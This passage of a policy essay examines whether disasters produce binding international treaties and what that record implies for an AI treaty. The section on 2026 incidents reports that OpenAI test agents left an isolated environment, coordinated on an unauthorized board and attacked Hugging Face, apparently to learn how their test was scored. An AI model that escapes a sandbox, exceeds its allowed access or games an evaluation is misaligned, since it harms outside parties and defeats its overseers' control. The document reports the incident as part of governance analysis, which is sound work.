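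The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. It largely follows a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963, so a prepared text was useful here too. The treaty is a less clear example of an agreement reached without a disaster, because the Cuban Missile Crisis and an American nuclear test that damaged satellites both happened in 1962. But neither was the kind of disaster in orbit that the treaty was meant to prevent.

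The treaties on Antarctica and outer space both restricted armed forces, a kind of limit that states accepted after only one of the 19 disasters that warranted it. States probably agreed to these two partly because they had little to give up, since no country had important bases in Antarctica or bombs in orbit. By contrast, Young (1989), in *The Arctic in World Affairs*, describes the Arctic as a convenient hiding place for submarines with nuclear missiles, which he thought made demilitarizing it on the Antarctic model unlikely. States can therefore sometimes agree without a disaster, and agreement is easier if they begin before any of them depends on the activity they want to restrict.

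Most treaties have nothing to do with disasters. States signed 4,265 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2020, while the peacetime disasters in the main tally led to 11 agreements or sets of agreements. Even if the event lists included only a tenth of the agreements that followed disasters, the total would be about 110, or less than 3% of all multilateral treaties.

Two liability conventions for spills allow a closer comparison, because the same organization worked on both and used the same basic design. States adopted the convention for oil less than three years after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. No such disaster prompted the convention for hazardous cargo. A conference failed to agree on a text in 1984, and the system will take effect only in 2027. The disaster cannot explain the whole gap, because hazardous cargo is also harder to regulate than oil.

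### Disasters without a draft and drafts without a treaty

The fourth test only moderately supports Kingdon's prediction. Three Mile Island fits it only partly. The IAEA already had a model agreement on emergency assistance in 1979, but no draft on early warning is known, and the accident led only to guidelines. Nine disasters led to binding agreements even though no earlier draft is known. Officials wrote those agreements after the disasters, and political interest lasted long enough for them to finish. The opportunity a disaster creates may therefore last several years, longer than Kingdon's theory suggests.

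A draft does not guarantee a treaty either. Maritime lawyers wrote a draft convention on offshore drilling craft in 1977, but no treaty followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Russia published a draft convention on information security in 2011, and Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" three months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Neither that attack nor NotPetya led to a treaty. After Fukushima, Switzerland wrote a short and precise amendment, but the countries with the most old reactors rejected it.

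A prepared text therefore seems to affect how quickly states agree more than whether they agree. Whether they agree depends more on what Kingdon calls favourable politics, which a draft cannot create. This is also consistent with Levy and colleagues, who distinguish between an issue reaching the international agenda and states settling the terms. A disaster helps most at the first stage. By the second, governments are comparing costs, and many disasters that received enormous attention never led to an agreement.

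### Rivers in a warming climate

The 17% success rate is not enough to test Young's claim that shocks make agreement more likely, because a test would also require knowing how often states reach similar agreements in comparable periods without a disaster. Such comparisons are rare in this field, but two economists were able to make one for treaties on shared rivers and lakes.

The study recorded which pairs of countries sharing a river basin signed water treaties, and when. It then compared average temperature and rainfall in 1961–1975 with the averages for 1993–2007, and tested whether pairs whose climate had changed more had also become more likely to sign. Looking at changes within each pair removes the influence of anything permanent, such as geography or a long-standing rivalry.

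A rise of one degree Celsius increased the likelihood of signing a water treaty by 16.6%. Lower rainfall also made treaties more likely. The result held for treaties on environmental protection and on economic development, and for treaties with strong terms. Higher temperatures in the two years before a treaty also raised the chance of signing it, but the long-run effect was larger.

The evidence from shared rivers supports the general idea that outside pressure can push states to agree, but we can infer little from it about disasters. Warming is gradual and persistent, so governments that do nothing this year face the same problem next year, whereas after an oil spill the beaches recover and voters lose interest. Drier conditions may hurt both countries on a river, while a disaster often has one culprit who fears new rules. Neighbours on a river also have to deal with each other indefinitely.

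Most water treaties have few members. The economists found that temperature and rainfall both mattered for treaties with fewer than 30 signatories, but the effect disappeared for larger ones. This seriously limits how well the finding applies to worldwide agreements. The method also cannot rule out other changes in the places that warmed most, such as faster growth in farming or population.

Research on domestic policy gives less reason to expect sudden shocks to produce reform. One study found that financial crises had no effect on structural economic reforms in democracies, and that autocracies reversed reforms in several sectors after a crisis.

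### What standing organizations add

One way permanent organizations can help is by keeping rejected proposals available. Most governments forget these proposals when ministers and officials change, but an organization's staff can store, update and reintroduce them. Double hulls at IMO and the hijacking convention at ICAO were both proposed before the disasters that led states to adopt them.

The second is the authority to bring rivals together, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl and ICAO did after KAL 007. An organization's head can also propose compromises that no government would accept from an opponent. Levy and colleagues found that in virtually every successful case, one or more individuals provided leadership at turning points. People such as Blix and Tolba could lead in this way partly because of the offices they held.

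The third is a fast procedure for making rules binding.

### How tacit acceptance works

Under the traditional rule, an amendment takes effect only when enough governments have formally accepted it. IMO's members amended the 1960 version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments entered into force. Most governments had no objection to them but had not got around to accepting them.

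Tacit acceptance reverses the effect of doing nothing. Amendments to MARPOL's technical rules go through these steps:

1. A state proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. A committee open to all parties adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the parties voting.
3. The committee sets a deadline for objections, at least ten months away.
4. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object by then, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
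5. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every party that has not objected.

The committee adopted the double-hull rules in March 1992, the deadline for objections passed in January 1993, and the rules took effect that July. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 80 support an amendment, ten oppose it and 60 do nothing. Under a traditional rule that requires two thirds to accept, the amendment fails because it has 80 acceptances and needs 100. Under tacit acceptance, the 60 that do nothing count as accepting, so the amendment succeeds and binds 140 states, unless the ten opponents have half the world's shipping.

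That last condition protects the large shipping registers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they would need few allies to block a rule. The procedure covers only amendments to existing rules, so a new treaty on a new subject still needs ratification.

### Aviation standards and health regulations

ICAO and WHO have similar procedures, with different ways for a state to stay out.

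| Organization | Who adopts the rule | How a state stays out | Whether objections can stop the rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO (MARPOL's technical rules) | Two thirds of the parties voting | Objects before the deadline | Yes: a third of the parties, or half of world tonnage |
| ICAO (technical standards) | Two thirds of the Council | Reports that its own rules differ | Yes: a majority of member states |
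| WHO (health regulations) | A majority of the World Health Assembly | Rejects the rule or enters a reservation before the deadline | No |

ICAO can adopt standards very quickly. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its Council adopted a standard that required reinforced cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft. But these standards bind states only weakly, because a state that finds one impractical can report a difference at any time. Changes to the Chicago Convention itself, such as the ban on shooting at airliners, cannot be made through this quick procedure.

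After COVID-19, WHO members adopted two agreements under different procedures. The amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every member that does not opt out. WHO notified members of the changes in September 2024, they had ten months to reject them, and the amendments took effect for most members two months later. The Pandemic Agreement, which each state must ratify to be bound, is still not open for signature. Procedure explains only part of this delay, because an opt-out would not have resolved the harder bargain over pathogens and vaccines. Governments might have refused to adopt such terms if silence would have bound them.

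### Organizations that produced only soft law

Standing organizations are not enough by themselves to produce binding rules after a disaster. Of the 55 peacetime disasters in fields where an organization could make such rules, 43 (78%) led to none. IMO existed during all 20 of the largest tanker spills and adopted binding rules after three of them. Some of the other spills needed no new rule because earlier treaties already covered them, but that does not explain every failure.

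After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the IAEA had technical staff and members from both sides of the main political divide, but only Chernobyl led to treaties. The existence of such an organization therefore cannot explain the difference.

The Basel Committee had expert staff, regular meetings and years of prepared texts, but its members still preferred standards without legal force. Its lack of binding power, like the UN space committee's consensus rule, partly reflects what governments wanted. Similarly, shipping states agreed to IMO's tacit acceptance procedure because they already wanted common rules for trade, which probably explains some of the success credited to the procedure.

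The aftermath of the West African Ebola epidemic is harder to reconcile with the claim that organizations make the difference. WHO already had the opt-out procedure, and everyone knew that dozens of countries had ignored its advice on travel. The Assembly could have amended the Regulations by majority vote but did not.

Fast procedures also start only after states have voted for a rule. In October 2025 the IMO was due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have taken effect through tacit acceptance. The United States campaigned against it and threatened its supporters with sanctions and port fees. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so the period for objections never began.

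## What the record implies for a treaty after an AI disaster

Some writers on AI expect governments to cooperate only after something has gone badly wrong. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", and gives the League of Nations, the United Nations and the IAEA as examples. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

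Chesterman says only that a crisis is necessary for a treaty, and he sees little willingness to coordinate on AI. Liao expects a rethink, which could end in a treaty, a voluntary code or new national laws. The stronger claim, that a serious AI disaster would bring states to a binding treaty, requires disasters to be sufficient, but states adopted nothing binding after 65 of the 78 peacetime catastrophes in the main tally (83%). Even in one of Chesterman's examples, where they did agree, states took more than 11 years after Hiroshima to approve the IAEA's statute.

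### The incidents of 2026 and the steps that followed

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

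Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A separate breach of an Australian government portal that year is not known to have led to any international agreement.

Governments took several steps on AI in the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took part | Form |
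|---|---|---|---|
| September | Call for binding oversight of the most advanced AI | Over 20 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| 25 September | Dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | United States and China | Announcement after a summit |
| 29 September | White House accord on AI safety | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary accord |
| 19 November | Human control of major military actions | United States and China | Spoken understanding |
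| 21 November | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons | Scores of countries | Mandate for further talks |
| November | Safety summit in Barbados | Governments, companies and scientists | No treaty intended |

The incident channel is the closest of these to an agreement on disasters. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

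The White House accord would not be an international agreement even if it were binding, because Trump signed it with company executives rather than other governments. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly about self-regulation.

Bessent announced the military understanding on television on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent also described its scope in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second probably would not. Global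 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

It is hard to tell how much further the United States would go. Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

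### Whether the incidents caused these steps

None of these steps is known to pass the tracing test for the July attack. Berkowitz names no incident as the reason for the channel, and neither does Bessent in the reported parts of his speech. The two governments agreed on an incident channel ten weeks after an AI company's agents had attacked another company, which suggests a link, but governments were already worried. Chesterman writes that the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had raised concern about cybersecurity by the middle of 2026, and that such concerns had led the Trump administration to arrange voluntary government checks on new models.

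The military understanding has an even earlier precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The July attack therefore counts as "no agreement" for now. The code would change to "soft law" if a drafting record or an official history linked the attack to the incident channel or the September declaration. The attack's ten-year window stays open until July 2036. The attack resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl, since nobody is known to have been hurt and both companies are American, so it is a weak test of what a serious disaster would do.

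### How AI compares with the earlier cases

**Responsibility** was clear within days in July because OpenAI investigated its own agents and reported what it found, but it might not be clear after a worse event. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a government that used AI in a secret attack would have strong reason to deny it. Chesterman suggests a minimum rule that an AI system's actions must always be traceable to a person, company or state. Without a rule like this, an AI disaster could end in the same disputes as NotPetya, and no event with hidden or disputed responsibility has led to a binding agreement.

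A large AI disaster would likely cause harm across borders, since software and biological weapons both spread easily, which would make a treaty more likely. But if an American system mostly harmed Americans, the United States could respond with its own laws, as it did after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

No standing organization has the power to make binding rules on AI. The UN's new scientific panel, which first met in July 2026, can assess evidence but not regulate. Chesterman recalls that when UN members discussed AI institutions at a summit in 2024, there was no support for anything ambitious, and money was even scarcer. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed exploring a UN framework convention, a broad treaty to which states could add detailed rules later. He also said AI might need a body with some of the IAEA's functions (Garekar 2026, *Singapore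 proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

States can still write a treaty without a dedicated body. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, though no disaster had prompted it. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but excludes national defence.

**A rule on the leading powers' own programmes** looks like the least promising kind of AI agreement. The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, give some idea of the difficulty. The UN has discussed these weapons since 2013. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days in 2027. They could build on a text of possible elements that experts had agreed on in September.

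The November conference instead told states to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing them to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Chesterman observes that states better able to deploy the weapons have generally been less willing to accept even non-binding limits. The same forum banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies depended on them. It may be too late to act that early on autonomous weapons, which Ukraine already uses.

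A limit on AI development would probably face much the same resistance as a limit on weapons, which states accepted after only one of 19 disasters. Governments treat AI as a source of national power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Private companies build the most advanced AI, so a limit on it might also resemble a rule on tankers. Some company leaders have asked for a slowdown, whereas DuPont long opposed limits on CFCs, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

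### What the draft treaties would require

Researchers have already written many proposals, some as full treaty texts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most would regulate models whose training uses more than a set number of calculations. The amount of calculation used in training, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and inspectors can estimate it from the chips a developer uses. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ calculations in the strictest proposal to 10²⁵ in the most lenient.

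One of the most demanding drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be made safe. Under the plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

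- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training above 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments track new chips and search for existing ones, and inspectors have continuing physical access to them.
- States prohibit research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.

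By 2025, developers had already used more than the limit of 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, five times the limit.

A rough calculation shows why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Sixteen hidden chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model of the same ability would take about 4 × 10²² operations, and the hidden chips could train it in under two months.

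A fixed threshold would therefore soon be out of date. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have governments reconsider it every year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. Ratifying each change would take too long, so an AI agreement would need something like the IMO's tacit acceptance. Scher and colleagues would instead let a small council, initially just the United States and China, run the agreement. That would be faster but give other countries little say in rules that bind them.

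The end of a ban would also be hard to negotiate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. They mostly specify how a single state can leave. Scher and colleagues want their limits to last until researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problem of controlling AI. A country that had fallen behind in AI might be reluctant to agree that this condition had been met.

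These drafts make a treaty less dependent on what officials can write in a crisis. But international organizations had issued the texts that helped after Chernobyl and Koko, while independent researchers wrote most of the AI drafts, which makes them more like Microsoft's proposed "Digital Geneva Convention". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In the earlier cases, a prepared text shortened negotiations but did little to make governments want an agreement.

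### Whether a much larger disaster would be different

An AI disaster could be larger than anything on the event lists, which is a serious reason to distrust the 17% rate. States adopted binding agreements after most of the deadliest wars and after COVID-19, by far the most disruptive of the declared health emergencies. But neither the influenza pandemic of 1918 nor the Fukushima accident produced a treaty.

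The world wars left victors who could dictate terms, which most imaginable AI disasters would not. If an AI system caused a pandemic or shut down power grids, the United States and China would probably both survive and suspect each other of using the crisis to get ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the criticism that AI lacks the international consensus that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Even with that consensus, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

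A disaster might also make governments more willing to sign a limit on AI, but by then the limit could be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that states must stop before anyone trains a system able to cause mass harm. Afterwards, governments would have to control who runs existing models as well as who trains new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. More countries would also have the necessary chips by then.

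*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal efforts in response to warnings from company leaders. Governments may not need to wait for a new treaty, because existing law offers some starting points. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. That duty could apply to a government that knew an AI company's agents were attacking foreign networks and did nothing.

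Such a claim would be much harder to make if the government had not known. International cases are also slow. ICAO's Council did not find that Russia had broken air law until almost 11 years after MH17 was destroyed. Existing law may help a victim obtain compensation, but it sets no agreed limit on how powerful an AI system a company may build.

### A duty to warn or a limit on development

Judging by the record, a treaty after an AI disaster is much more likely to require governments to notify and assist each other than to limit AI development. The conventions that followed Chernobyl required warnings and offers of help but no changes to reactors, and the hotline agreement after the Cuban Missile Crisis did not remove any missiles. A similar AI agreement might require a government to tell others promptly when a system on its territory attacks foreign networks or escapes its developer's control.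 The government would also have to explain what the system can do, how to recognize it and how to stop it.

States would give up little by agreeing to this, and many would benefit from the assistance. High-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The United States and China have already accepted the basic idea, but they have not announced a definition of a serious incident or a list of what to report. The IAEA's guidelines supplied those details for nuclear accidents in 1985. Officials could write them for AI now as voluntary guidance, and a later treaty could copy them.

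A notification treaty would have gaps. A government can report only what it knows, so it would also need a national law requiring companies to report to it. Technical details in a notification could help attackers or reveal a country's capabilities to a rival, and governments would want exceptions for military systems, as they did in 1986. The treaty would not have given Hugging Face any warning in July, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

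The 17% rate is a reasonable starting point for the chance that a serious AI disaster would lead to some binding agreement within ten years. A duty to warn might have a somewhat better chance, because it would place little burden on states and would fill a gap in existing law, although the lack of a suitable organization makes it less likely. 5% seems a better starting point for a limit on development that binds both the United States and China. Both figures involve a good deal of judgement, and both would be higher if the two governments began negotiating a limit before the disaster.

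Scholefield and colleagues propose an intermediate treaty that would require audits of the most powerful models and let a network of national safety institutes pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. The audits might be negotiable, because American and Chinese officials already plan to compare their testing methods. The power to pause would be much harder to obtain, because each government would have to let foreign experts help decide whether its leading companies could continue. Nuclear regulators have never gained that power over one another's reactors, even after Chernobyl and Fukushima.
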